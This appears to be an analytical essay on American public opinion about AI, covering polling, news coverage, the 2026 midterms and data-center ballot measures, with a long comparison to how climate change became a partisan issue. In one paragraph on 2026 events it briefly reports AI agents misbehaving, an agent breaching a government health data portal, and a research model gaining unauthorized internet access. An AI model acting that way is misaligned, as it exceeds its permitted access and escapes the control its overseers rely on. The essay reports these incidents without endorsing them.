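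The best estimate for the turning point is April 18, 2025, with a standard error of 19 days, so the true date probably lies between the middle of March and the end of May. This is far more precise than a yearly survey could be, though Jones calls this part of his analysis speculative. His model assumes exactly one turning point and explains only about a quarter of the variation in the daily averages. Most of the rest is probably noise, because each average covers only 11 people.

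Jones found a fall in support while Pew Research Center found almost no change in concern. One reason is that his seven-point scale registers a move from strong to weak agreement, which a choice among three answers may miss. His sample was also younger than the country, with two-thirds of respondents under 45 and only about one in 20 aged 65 or older. Support also fell faster among the young in his data. His model implies that the yearly decline was about 0.37 points steeper at age 25 than at age 65, so a sample with the right number of older people would probably have shown a smaller decline. The two sources agree on the young despite using different questions and different samples.

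The survey also invites people to explain their answers, and 5,965 did. Jones suspected that people were mentioning water and electricity more often, and found that the odds of an explanation containing one of these words rose about 6.5-fold each year. In 2024 someone who opposed AI might write about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films, but by 2026 more people had begun to mention utilities.

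Jones thinks his data contradict stories of extreme change. In May 2026 the average respondent still slightly supported further development. By extending the trend line, he predicted that the average would be almost exactly zero in December 2026 and turn negative in 2027, though he admitted that this method was perhaps ill-advised.

### What news and search data show

Coverage of AI had also surged before 2023. Before ChatGPT was released, Nguyen and Hekman counted articles about AI published over 11 years in four American and British outlets, and found that coverage had been declining since 2018. They suggested that 2018 was the peak of a "hype cycle."

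In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage of AI in the six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, with coverage in the six months after. They collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News and the Times of India. Coverage rose tenfold after the release. Sentences about AI also became more likely to involve danger, and experts and political leaders appeared in them more often.

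The number of articles probably did rise, but it is less certain that it rose tenfold. The team found the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages and so may have missed more of the older ones. Other evidence also suggests that coverage grew. Columbia Journalism Review found that American television stations began to carry chatbot stories almost daily in early 2023, with the business channel CNBC showing the most.

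Coverage of catastrophic AI risks grew less than coverage of AI overall. *Setting the AI Agenda* reports that in Sweden, the number of articles about short-term risks rose steeply from January 2023, while the number about long-term risks, which include threats to humanity's existence, rose more modestly. If American editors made similar choices, a typical American reader in spring 2023 learned more about present harms than about extinction.

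The risk of extinction did draw attention for a time, though. On June 8, 2023, a blogger at the University of Nottingham searched the British press and found more than 2,000 articles that mentioned AI together with "existential risk."

Researchers have measured the rise in coverage much better than its fall. The articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected stop on May 31, 2023, one day after the best-known warning about extinction. The longest series is yearly. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tracks the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risks, which grew from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with especially sharp growth after 2022. Because the *Journal* is a business newspaper, many of these articles presumably concern risks to companies and investors. The yearly figures show no sign that interest in the subject as a whole has faded, but week-long spikes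 would not be visible in them.

Attention to extinction risk seems to have followed a different pattern. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), an essay by a critic of such warnings, describes a "dramatic resurgence" of claims about existential risk in 2025. This implies an earlier lull, so the warnings of 2023 probably lost attention for a time, though the evidence is one critic's impression rather than a count.

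Search data are hard to interpret because the results can depend on the search term. Ryazanov and colleagues report that Google searches for AI and ChatGPT rose after ChatGPT's launch to several orders of magnitude above the previous year's level. Jones found that searches for "artificial intelligence" in 2025 were only double their level five years earlier. Both findings can be true, because many people who type "ChatGPT" into Google just want to open it, and counting those searches measures the product's popularity.

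### What could have caused the jump of 2023

Pew Research Center finished its 2022 survey on December 18, less than three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Concern was still at 38%, so the release did not alarm people immediately. Concern had risen to 52% by the next survey, and nearly every event that might explain the increase happened between the two surveys.

In the first months of 2023, tens of millions of people tried a chatbot, and television covered the subject almost every day. On March 22 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In late May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a 22-word statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers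 included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to push for a long menu of remedies. Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) attributes the statement's brevity to the signers' disagreements about what the threat would look like and how to stop it. In June, *Time* magazine put "The End of Humanity" on its cover. Techdirt's *2023*, a hostile account of that spring, describes newsrooms competing for the most frightening headline.

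*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the extinction statement in a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group. The poll can't show whether the warnings changed opinion, because nobody had put the same sentence to voters before the spring. It also asked people whether they agreed with a statement, a format that inflates agreement. In a later survey with the same wording, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed.

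The jump of 2023 has at least three plausible explanations. People may have been frightened by the experts' warnings. They may have tried a chatbot and drawn their own conclusions about their jobs or their children's homework. Or the amount of coverage may have turned vague unease into an opinion. Concern rose by similar amounts in every age group, which suggests a cause that reached young and old alike, such as the news. This counts somewhat against personal use as the main explanation, since young people use chatbots more. But the age pattern doesn't show whether the warnings or the rest of the coverage had the effect. Ryazanov and colleagues say they did not establish what caused the change in news language either. Editors may also have run more stories about danger because their readers were already worried.

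Concern was as high in 2026 as in August 2023, though the open letter was already old news by the summer of 2023. It seems more likely that new products, new warnings or news of layoffs renewed the worry than that the 2023 warnings kept it high for years. To find out, researchers would need a group of people who heard the warnings in 2023 and nothing about AI afterward, and no such group exists.

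### Events in 2025 and 2026

The date of the turning point in Jones's survey is weak evidence of its cause. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI gets out of control, appeared in early April 2025, about two weeks before his best estimate of the turning point. President Trump announced sweeping tariffs at about the same time, and stock markets fell. The window from March to May includes both of these and dozens of other events, and Jones does not claim that any of them turned opinion. Dates are more useful for ruling causes out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, may have affected opinion later, but it did not start the decline because it came out in September 2025.

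In 2026 the bad news about AI came from the companies themselves. Fortune reported in October that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. One of the company's agents also breached an Australian government health data portal in June, and the magazine Information Age reported that the government did not hear of it until September. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was pausing part of its training for two weeks. In a second pause, from September 20 to October 1, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. By mid-September, leaders of the largest AI companies had publicly supported slowing development, and the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers were suing over it.

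These events seem likely to alarm people, but the available series end too early to show whether they did. Pew Research Center finished its survey on June 28, and the data that Jones analyzed end on May 31. Autumn polls found very high support for safety rules. In late September, 91% of adults told Quinnipiac University that guardrails on AI were important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). But without earlier answers to the same questions, we can't tell whether support had risen since the previous year.

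Jones's system is still running, so his data will cover August and September, but they may not settle the matter because only a very large shock would show up clearly within a month. Comparing the two weeks before an event with the two weeks after it gives him 154 people on each side. His respondents differ so widely that chance alone could produce a gap of almost 0.4 points between two groups of that size, while the net decline over his first two years was about 0.5.

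Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, believes that warnings from AI executives about job losses and other dangers have made people more anxious (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). This is plausible, since a company has little obvious reason to frighten people about its own product, but it is still an informed guess.

### AI as the most important problem

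Concern about AI is widespread, but the issue has very low salience. When Gallup asked Americans in September 2026 to name the most important problem, 1% gave an answer that it coded as "advancement of computers/technology." By comparison, 31% named economic problems, 30% the government and poor leadership, and 10% immigration.

Technology had also been at 1% in April and August, but below 0.5% from May to July. In a sample of 1,200, the size Gallup (2026) used in July, the rise could be a difference of seven people.

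The coding could hide some concern about AI, since an answer like "AI is taking our jobs" may be counted under unemployment. But unemployment and jobs together were at only 1% in September and never above 3% between January and August, so even if all of those answers were about AI, the total would stay under 5%. Gallup also records more than one problem per person. The September answers add up to 133%, so many people named a second problem, but it was hardly ever AI.

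Pew Research Center got a similar result in July 2026 when it asked an open question about congressional candidates. Two percent wrote down technology or AI, the same share as named crime and twice the share that named education or the environment. An issue named by so few people can go unnoticed in politics, and it seems that few in politics noticed this one. In April, 6% of senior congressional staff told Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) that AI or data centers would be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living.

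### The midterm elections of November 2026

Polls differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters in the 2026 midterms. In an October AP-NORC survey, 35% of adults counted AI among the most important issues for their vote. Respondents could pick as many issues as they liked, and 85% picked the economy, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. In a Gallup survey the same month, 30% of registered voters called the construction of data centers extremely important to their vote. On election day, more than half of voters said data centers were a major factor, although they were not the most crucial issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). When the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked after the election what had driven people's votes, AI came last, at 1%.

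| Poll | What it asked | Result for AI or data centers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important issues for your vote? | 35% (AI) |
| Gallup, October | Extremely important to your vote? | 30% (data centers) |
| CBS News exit polls, November | A major factor in your vote? | More than half (data centers) |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1% (AI) |

The figure falls sharply when voters weigh data centers against other issues. A voter who doesn't have to choose between issues can call data centers a major factor and then vote based on the price of groceries. The exact wording of Cygnal's result matters, but it is hard to judge because the firm's founder gave the result during a webinar. Still, the result is close to what Gallup finds every month.

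The large election surveys suggest that few voters considered AI the top issue. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reported that economic issues concerned voters most in the NBC exit polls. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, about four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten chose the state of democracy. The remaining three in ten were split among all other issues.

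Yet when voters could decide on data centers directly, the side opposing development won 40 of the 41 local ballot contests that Mills counted. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. In Ohio, data centers were an issue in the Senate race, and opponents of local construction backed the winner, Sherrod Brown, according to CBS News (2026).

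These results are consistent with the 1% because voters give an opinion on one subject in a ballot measure and can still vote on the economy elsewhere on the same ballot. An issue with very low salience can produce lopsided votes when people vote on it separately. The 41 places are not typical of the country, since towns hold votes on data centers because someone wants to build one there or fears that one will be built.

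It is less clear how much these votes had to do with AI. People complained about electricity bills and water, complaints they might also make about an aluminum smelter. In Cygnal's focus groups, participants called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Persily thought broader anxiety about AI affected how people saw the buildings, but warned against dismissing the practical objections as irrational. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain less about any particular thing AI had done than about a world changing too fast for them to control. Hardly any of these concerns were about catastrophic risk, and restricting a data center in one county does little to prevent a catastrophe if the company can build in another.

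### Which stage of the cycle this resembles

None of Downs's five stages describes public attention to AI well overall. The jump in 2023 resembles his alarmed discovery, since many people became worried within a few months of dramatic news. But he was describing problems that dominate public debate for a while, and AI never did. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, 86% of Americans told Gallup that the country's most important problem was an economic one. The years since 2023 don't resemble his gradual decline either. Concern has held steady, and support for developing AI has fallen among the people Jones surveys. Only 1% of people name AI as the most important problem, so that share has little room to fall.

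The stage in which people discover what they would have to give up for a solution has barely begun. Voters in 2026 complained about the effects of building AI, such as higher electricity bills, but few people have had to think about the sacrifices needed to make it safe. The 86% who say they would accept slower development in return for safety standards have not yet had to live with that tradeoff.

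Each risk is better placed separately in Downs's cycle. Catastrophic risk is closest to the pre-problem stage, in which experts are alarmed but the public mostly thinks about other things, though the warnings of 2023 and 2025 interrupted that stage. Fear of job losses is spreading, fastest among people who are just starting work, but it isn't yet a large share of the answers to Gallup. Concern about data centers has gone furthest, reaching the stage of alarmed discovery in 2026, with local laws as part of the response. If Downs is right about data centers, interest will drop once towns learn how much tax revenue and construction work they give up.

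Public attention to AI could also stay roughly where it is. In September 2026, 1% of Americans named the environment, pollution or climate change as the most important problem, the same share as named technology, even though environmental problems have had decades of news coverage, several waves of public alarm and a large movement behind them.

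## How climate change became a party issue in the United States

In 1990, Republicans and Democrats in the United States were about equally worried about global warming. By 2026, the two parties' supporters disagreed about whether it had begun, what was causing it and whether the government should do more about it. This change is unusually well documented because pollsters have asked some of the same questions for decades.

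### From near agreement to a gap of over 50 points

*A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber, 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked people how much they personally worried about six environmental problems, including global warming, air pollution and the loss of rainforests. Guber scored each answer from 0 to 3, for a total between 0 and 18. She then estimated the gap between a conservative Republican and a liberal Democrat of the same age, education, income, race and gender. The gap was about 1 point in 1990, 2 points in 2000 and 4.5 points in 2010. Even in 2010, party, ideology and these traits together accounted for only 16% of the variation in worry, up from 2% in 1990.

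Politicians divided over the environment much earlier than the public did. Votes in Congress on environmental bills already split along party lines in the 1970s, while studies of the public kept finding that party made little difference to people's views.

An early sign of a split among voters over climate came with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which rich countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. For *The impact of the fall 1997 debate about global warming* (2000), Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser surveyed Americans just before and just after President Bill Clinton's campaign for the treaty. Their article in *Resources*, *American Opinion on Global Warming*, gives the main figures. The share of Americans who believed the world had probably been getting warmer barely changed, from 77% before the campaign to 79% afterward. But it rose from 72% to 86% among strong Democrats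 and only from 68% to 69% among strong Republicans, widening the gap between them from 4 points to 17. The share who believed the world would get warmer in the future fell from 67% to 55% among strong Republicans and stayed at about 75% among strong Democrats.

These groups were small. If each had about 100 people in each survey, chance alone could change the gap by 13 points. All four reported gaps widened, by 7 to 13 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the same people answered all four questions, so the results are not independent.

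The media then turned to other subjects, and climate change barely came up in the 2000 presidential campaign. The gap kept growing anyway. Gallup has regularly asked Americans when the effects of global warming will begin. The table gives the share who say that they already have, from Guber for 1998, from McCright and Dunlap (2011), in *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, for 2001 to 2010, and from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* for 2026:

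| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 33 |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 |

The 2008 gap looks a point too small because of rounding. The last row isn't quite comparable with the others. Judging by their sample sizes, McCright and Dunlap seem to have counted people who lean toward a party as its supporters, while Gallup counted them as independents in 2026. Leaners usually hold milder views, so the 2026 gap would probably be somewhat smaller under the older definition.

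Democrats moved further than Republicans on this question, although people often describe this history as Republicans turning against climate science. The Democratic share rose by 36 points between 1998 and 2026, while the Republican share fell by 19. Until 2008, almost all of the growth in the gap between the parties came from Democrats. Republicans moved slightly more on the cause of warming, though. Between 2001 and 2026, the share blaming human activity rose from 72% to 90% among Democrats and fell from 52% to 28% among Republicans.

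### The peak of 2006 and 2007 and what followed

Attention peaked in the middle of this period. *An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary about former vice president Al Gore's campaign on global warming, came out in 2006. The next year the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, called the evidence of warming "unequivocal" and shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Gore. Big Think said media attention reached a historic high in 2006, while the sociologist Robert Brulle, quoted in Solving for Pattern's *Robert Brulle* (2013), put the peak in 2007 and 2008. The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in 2007.

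The share of Americans who worried a great deal about climate change was down to 28% by 2010, and by 2012 news coverage had fallen back to about its 2002 level. Possible causes include a deep recession, a new Democratic president who wanted a climate law, and the leak of climate scientists' emails in late 2009, which skeptics presented as proof of fraud. Guber noticed that worry about air and water pollution fell at the same time. Leaked emails about temperature records can hardly explain that, so at least part of the decline must have had a more general cause, and the recession is the obvious one.

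Concern about climate change later recovered, but not among Republicans. In March 2026, 44% of Americans worried a great deal about it, close to the record of 46% in 2020. Between 2009–2016 and the period since 2017, Gallup's average for worry rose from 49% to 69% among Democrats and from 29% to 45% among independents, but fell from 15% to 11% among Republicans. In 2026 it was 6% among Republicans, the lowest Gallup has recorded. An issue can therefore become far more polarized even as the country as a whole worries more about it.

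The gap on policy is similar. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) covers a March 2026 survey of 3,524 adults. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans in that survey wanted the federal government to do more. The gap on this question has been at least 51 points throughout the ten years that Pew has asked it.

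The size of a partisan gap in a survey depends on the answers people can choose from. Gallup found a gap of 62 points, while Pew found 54 in the same month. Gallup found that 64% of Americans blamed human activity for warming, compared with 48% in Pew's survey. Puresource News reported that 17% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure and 12% said there was no solid evidence of warming.

### From party leaders to voters

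The usual explanation for the split is that politicians divided first and the public followed. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller argued that the public divides along party lines when its leaders do, and that its response to an issue has little to do with ideology when leaders agree.

Party leaders took sides on climate change slowly and unevenly. In 1988 the Republican presidential candidate, George H. W. Bush, promised to fight the greenhouse effect. Republican leaders in Congress began attacking climate science after their party won control in 1994. But the parties still voted together on Kyoto in July 1997, when the Senate opposed, 95 to 0, any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. President George W. Bush's administration challenged climate science throughout the 2000s, and by the 2010 elections skepticism had become a requirement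 for Republican candidates.

Most voters learn of such positions from the news, often through short clips. In February 2015 the Republican senator James Inhofe brought a snowball into the Senate to cast doubt on global warming. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) records a Democratic colleague's reply that the choice was between the country's leading scientific organizations and "the Senator with the snowball." A viewer who knew nothing about the climate could still see which party was on which side. *Time to Wake Up* (2021), an analysis of speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015, found that what members said about climate change also changed with news stories and outside events, so politicians and journalists seem to have supplied each other with material.

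If voters pick up their party's position from the news, people who follow politics closely should adopt it first. McCright and Dunlap pooled ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 and found the largest gaps among people with degrees and people who said they understood global warming "very well." These are the shares who thought its effects had already begun:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap (points) |
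| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No college degree | 59% | 40% | 19 |
| College degree | 79% | 45% | 34 |
| Understand it less than "very well" | 62% | 44% | 18 |
| Understand it "very well" | 79% | 37% | 42 |

The Kyoto surveys seem to contradict this. Among people who said they knew little or nothing about global warming, the gap between strong Democrats and strong Republicans on whether the world had been warming grew from 1 point to 20. Among those who said they knew more, it grew only from 9 to 11. Krosnick and colleagues reasoned that during a public debate, people with firm opinions keep them, while people with weak ones look to a leader they trust.

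The two findings may apply to different moments. By September 1997 better-informed partisans were already 9 points apart, so they could have split first, and Clinton's campaign may have been prominent enough to reach everyone else. Once the campaign ended, less attentive people would have heard few reminders of their party's position. This is a guess, and the Kyoto subgroups were too small to support much more. Self-reported understanding is also a doubtful measure of attention, since people with strong opinions on a subject tend to think they understand it.

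Eventually the position becomes part of belonging to the party, and people who depart from it face consequences. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had proposed a carbon tax, lost his party's 2010 primary by about 40 points, though some of his other votes had also angered conservatives. Ordinary voters risk only an argument with their friends, but they also respond to party labels. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found in a national experiment and in interviews with four former members of Congress that both voters and politicians support climate policies when their own party proposes them. Their surveys also showed that most Republicans in 2014 and 2016 believed in climate change, though less firmly than Democrats did, which suggests that for these Republicans the dispute was at least partly about which party had proposed a policy.

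### Tests of the party explanation

The story fits the polls, but so might others. Researchers have therefore tried to measure how far opinion moves with politicians' statements.

In 2017 Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of public concern about climate change from 2002 to 2013. They compared it with extreme weather, scientific information, news coverage, cues from political leaders, campaigning by advocacy groups on both sides, and the economy. They measured leaders' cues by scoring press releases as supporting or opposing climate science and action. Cues, campaigning, weather and the economy all influenced concern, but publishing more scientific information had no effect. News coverage also influenced concern, though the amount of coverage depended largely on leaders and the economy.

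They had only about 50 quarters of data and warned that their full model was probably overfitted, meaning that it matched chance variation as well as real patterns. That warning matters for the weather result because *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, an earlier paper by the same two sociologists and J. Craig Jenkins, covered 2002 to 2010 and found that weather extremes had no effect. Political cues mattered in both papers. But the index covers the whole public, so it can help explain why concern rose and fell but not why the parties moved apart.

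In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) used nearly 200 polls to measure climate skepticism, quarterly for 2001 to 2014 and yearly back to 1986, and looked at Republicans separately. They also searched news stories by computer for possible causes. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in skepticism, including among Republicans. They concluded that Republicans had reacted against what they heard from Democratic leaders, rather than only following their own.

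The coverage Gore attracted may also have led Republicans to see climate change as a Democratic cause, as Guber suspected. But Gallup's polls do not suggest an immediate backlash against his 2006 film. The share of Republicans who thought warming had begun rose slightly, from 41% in March 2005 to 46% in March 2007. It fell from 42% in March 2008 to 32% in March 2009, after the financial crisis and the election of Barack Obama. The prospect of a climate law under a Democratic president seems a likelier trigger than the film, although belief among Democrats also fell that year, by 8 points.

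Time series can't establish causation. For example, a climate bill in Congress may prompt Democrats to talk about it and conservative commentators to attack it, and Republicans may be listening only to the commentators. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment, showing party cues to some of 3,000 Americans recruited online. The results supported their conclusion, though one message in a paid survey is a poor substitute for years of news.

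Many American conservatives doubt both climate change and evolution. *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) found that conservatives who followed more news were more skeptical about climate change but no more skeptical about evolution, on which politicians say much less. If conservatives simply distrusted scientists, following the news should have made the same difference to both beliefs. In the 1990s, before the media presented climate change as a partisan issue, politically attentive conservatives were more likely than liberals to believe scientists about it.

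Leaders may also follow their voters. A Republican politician who watched Inglis lose had good reason to voice skepticism, whatever he privately thought. The influence probably runs both ways, but Tesler's evidence from the 1990s is difficult to explain if conservative voters were leading all along. Some of the gap may also come from people changing parties rather than opinions. Guber used polls that questioned different people each time, as did McCright and Dunlap, so their data can't separate the two. Work that McCright and Dunlap cite suggests that people changing parties accounts for a good deal of the growing division on political issues generally.

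### Other explanations, and other countries

Comparisons with other countries help show the role of politics, because those countries have the same climate science and often similar industries but different politics. A 2018 study by Matthew Hornsey and colleagues compared the United States with 24 other countries and found that the link between conservative views and climate skepticism was stronger and more consistent in the United States. McCright, Dunlap and Sandra Marquart-Pyatt found in 2016 that people on the right in Western Europe were also less concerned about climate change than people on the left, but they found no such pattern in the formerly communist countries of the European Union. Rode (2021), citing work by Hornsey and colleagues, therefore goes a little too far in describing the political polarization of climate change as apparently unique to the American public.

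According to McCright and Dunlap, fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks began an organized campaign against climate science around the time of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. They promoted a few dissenting scientists, and reporters who felt obliged to present both sides gave these scientists far more space than their standing in the field justified. The campaign probably supplied many of the arguments Republican politicians used. It also helps explain why American newspapers were more likely than foreign ones to portray the science as uncertain.

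But the campaign had been running for years by 1998, when Republicans were as likely as Democrats to say that warming had begun. After Kyoto, many fossil fuel companies (though not ExxonMobil) stopped attacking the science and started advertising how green they were, yet the gap between the parties kept widening. The campaign also can't explain why Democrats became so much more certain. In an earlier study of news stories (2018), Merkley and Stecula found that organized skeptics appeared less often than politicians. If the campaign worked, it probably worked mainly by persuading Republican leaders and donors, who then influenced voters.

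**Solution aversion.** Cutting emissions usually requires regulation, taxes or an international treaty, and people who want a small government dislike all three. Someone who dislikes the remedy has a motive to doubt the problem, a tendency psychologists call solution aversion. This is a good explanation of why Republicans, rather than Democrats, became the skeptical party. It also fits older research, which found that liberals and conservatives worried equally about the environment but disagreed about what the government should do.

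Costs do not explain the timing so well, because conservatives disliked regulation just as much in 1990. The party's position also does not follow its economic principles very closely. In 2008 the Republican candidate for president, John McCain, proposed a cap-and-trade system, which limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits. In 2009 all but eight of the House Republicans who voted opposed a cap-and-trade bill written by Democrats. The two plans differed, and the recession had made any new cost less attractive, but cap-and-trade fit the party's economic principles as well as it had a year earlier. Britain faced costs too, and in 2008 its Conservatives voted with Labour for a law requiring deep cuts in emissions.

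The legal scholar Dan Kahan argues that people adopt the beliefs of the groups they depend on. One person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but the wrong opinion can lose that person the respect of friends and colleagues, so it makes sense for each person to go along with the group. In his scheme, people who value hierarchy and individual freedom tend to dismiss environmental risks, while people who value equality and community tend to take them seriously. He and several colleagues found in 2012 that cultural polarization was greatest among Americans with the most scientific knowledge and technical reasoning ability. stephentaylor.ca's *From the pages of Nature's Climate Change Journal* (2012) quotes the result approvingly, since it meant that skeptics were not simply ignorant.

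The theory explains why more education did not close the gap. But values change slowly, so they can't by themselves explain why the gap grew from nothing to 41 points in twelve years. People first had to learn which belief belonged to which group, and party leaders are the most likely source. In many other countries, conservatives with similar values never learned that their side was supposed to be skeptical. Both theories can explain why knowledgeable people are more polarized, because these people also hear more from politicians.

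The economy and the weather could affect how much the country worries about climate change, but neither can explain why Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions unless people already interpreted events along party lines. Both parties lived through the same recession and many of the same winters. The recession can explain why worry about climate change fell after 2007, along with worry about other environmental problems. Warm weather may raise it. Gallup found that in each of the three years when most Americans reported an unusually warm winter (2012, 2016 and 2017), the share who worried a great deal was at least five percentage points higher than the year before. However, three winters are not much evidence, and the 2017 poll also came just after Donald Trump became president.

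Party cues explain when climate change became a party issue, and why countries differ, better than the other explanations do. In Tesler's comparison, the United States was the only country where greater interest in politics went with both more skepticism about climate change among conservatives and more belief in it among liberals. Industry money and the cost of the remedies are more useful for explaining which side Republican leaders chose.

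Britain may provide another test of how much party leaders influence voters' views on climate change. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the climate law that her party had supported in 2008. If leaders' cues matter as much there as in the United States, Conservative voters should become more skeptical of climate change over the next few years, and the most politically attentive will probably change first. If they don't, polarization in the United States may have depended more on the two-party system or American media than most of these studies suggest.

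### Whether better framing repaired the divide

Many people who work on climate communication hoped they had just been using the wrong arguments. In 2013 Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published the best-known evidence for this view. They found that environmental messages in newspapers and public-service videos mostly appealed to preventing harm, a moral concern especially important to liberals. They then gave about 300 Americans one of three articles to read. One described the damage people do to nature and showed tree stumps and a dead coral reef. Another appealed to purity, which conservatives tend to value more than liberals do, and showed garbage in a forest and a person drinking dirty water. The third, a history of neckties, served as a control.

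Liberals had more pro-environmental attitudes than conservatives after reading the article on harm or the one on neckties. After the article on purity, the difference largely disappeared, and conservatives also expressed more belief in global warming. This was a striking result for one short text, but about 100 people read each article, and only some of them were conservatives, so the experiment could easily have missed a remaining difference. Garbage and dirty water also suit an appeal to purity much better than carbon dioxide, which is invisible.

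Later experiments had mixed results on whether appeals to conservative values reduce skepticism about climate change. In an experiment Graham Dixon discussed in an interview with the Niskanen Center, messages that stressed free-market ideas made conservatives less skeptical. RealClimate (2016) describes a test in which Jack Zhou gave 478 Republicans and Republican leaners messages linking climate change to free markets, national security, poverty or natural disasters, each attributed to either a Democratic or a Republican former congressman. The messages did not win these readers over, and Zhou concluded that Republicans rejected arguments against their party's position even when the arguments appealed to values they held.

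In 2016 the political scientists Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested whether Americans would be more supportive of climate policy if it was justified by its benefits for the economy, health or the community, instead of by the danger of climate change. Their paper, "Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy," reports survey experiments with these justifications, which advocates favored. None of them clearly increased support.

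These results don't flatly contradict Feinberg and Willer's. Feinberg and Willer tested a moral appeal to purity, whereas Bernauer and McGrath tested practical benefits, such as new jobs and cleaner air, that many of their respondents may have already heard about. Feinberg and Willer also measured attitudes toward the environment in general, which are probably easier to change than opinions on a policy the parties have fought over for years.

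In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team ran a much larger test, trying eleven interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a message built on values such as loyalty, authority and purity. The interventions had small effects, mostly limited to people who were not already skeptical. Making climate change feel close to home raised belief in it the most, by 2.3%, and writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%. Making people feel bad about climate change increased their willingness to post about it by 12.1%. No intervention got people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several got them to do less.

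The effects were small partly because belief and support were already high in most countries, which left little room for improvement. The study also wasn't designed to narrow the divide between the two American parties. But skeptics had the most room to change their views, and they hardly did. An effect of two or three points would matter in a close vote if it lasted, but it is tiny compared with the 56-point gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether the government should do more.

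Polls since 2013 show no sign that reframing has worked outside experiments, but few Republicans are likely to have heard an appeal to purity in ordinary life, so the idea hasn't had a real trial. A message also has to compete with everything else people hear from their own side. The Monkey Cage's *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they?* (2018) noted that the share of Republicans who saw a scientific consensus on climate change fell from 53% to 42% in one year while Scott Pruitt, who disputed climate science, ran the Environmental Protection Agency. Other events may have contributed to the drop, but no reframing experiment has moved Republicans that far in the other direction.

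Tesler's national survey experiment suggests that Americans would be less skeptical about human-caused warming if more Republicans in Congress believed in it. The Monkey Cage made a similar argument in 2018. By then, several Republicans in Congress had criticized Pruitt's spending, but few had questioned his rejection of climate science.

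## How far AI has become a party issue

By the end of 2026, AI was only partly a party issue in the United States. Most Democrats and most Republicans wanted more regulation, and each party's leaders disagreed about how much. But Democrats had become more worried than Republicans on most measures, and the gap had grown on several questions that pollsters had repeated.

### Republicans worried more at first

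The table gives the share of each party's supporters who said that AI's growing use in daily life made them more concerned than excited. Most of the figures come from Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. The Republican figure for 2021 is approximate, because it rests on Tech Brew (2025), which put the gap in that year at about 15 points:

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans (points) |
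| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31% | about 46% | about −15 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |

Concern rose steeply in both parties between 2021 and 2023. Over the next two years it fell nine points among Republicans and rose five among Democrats. These changes nearly canceled out, which helps explain why the national figure looks flat.

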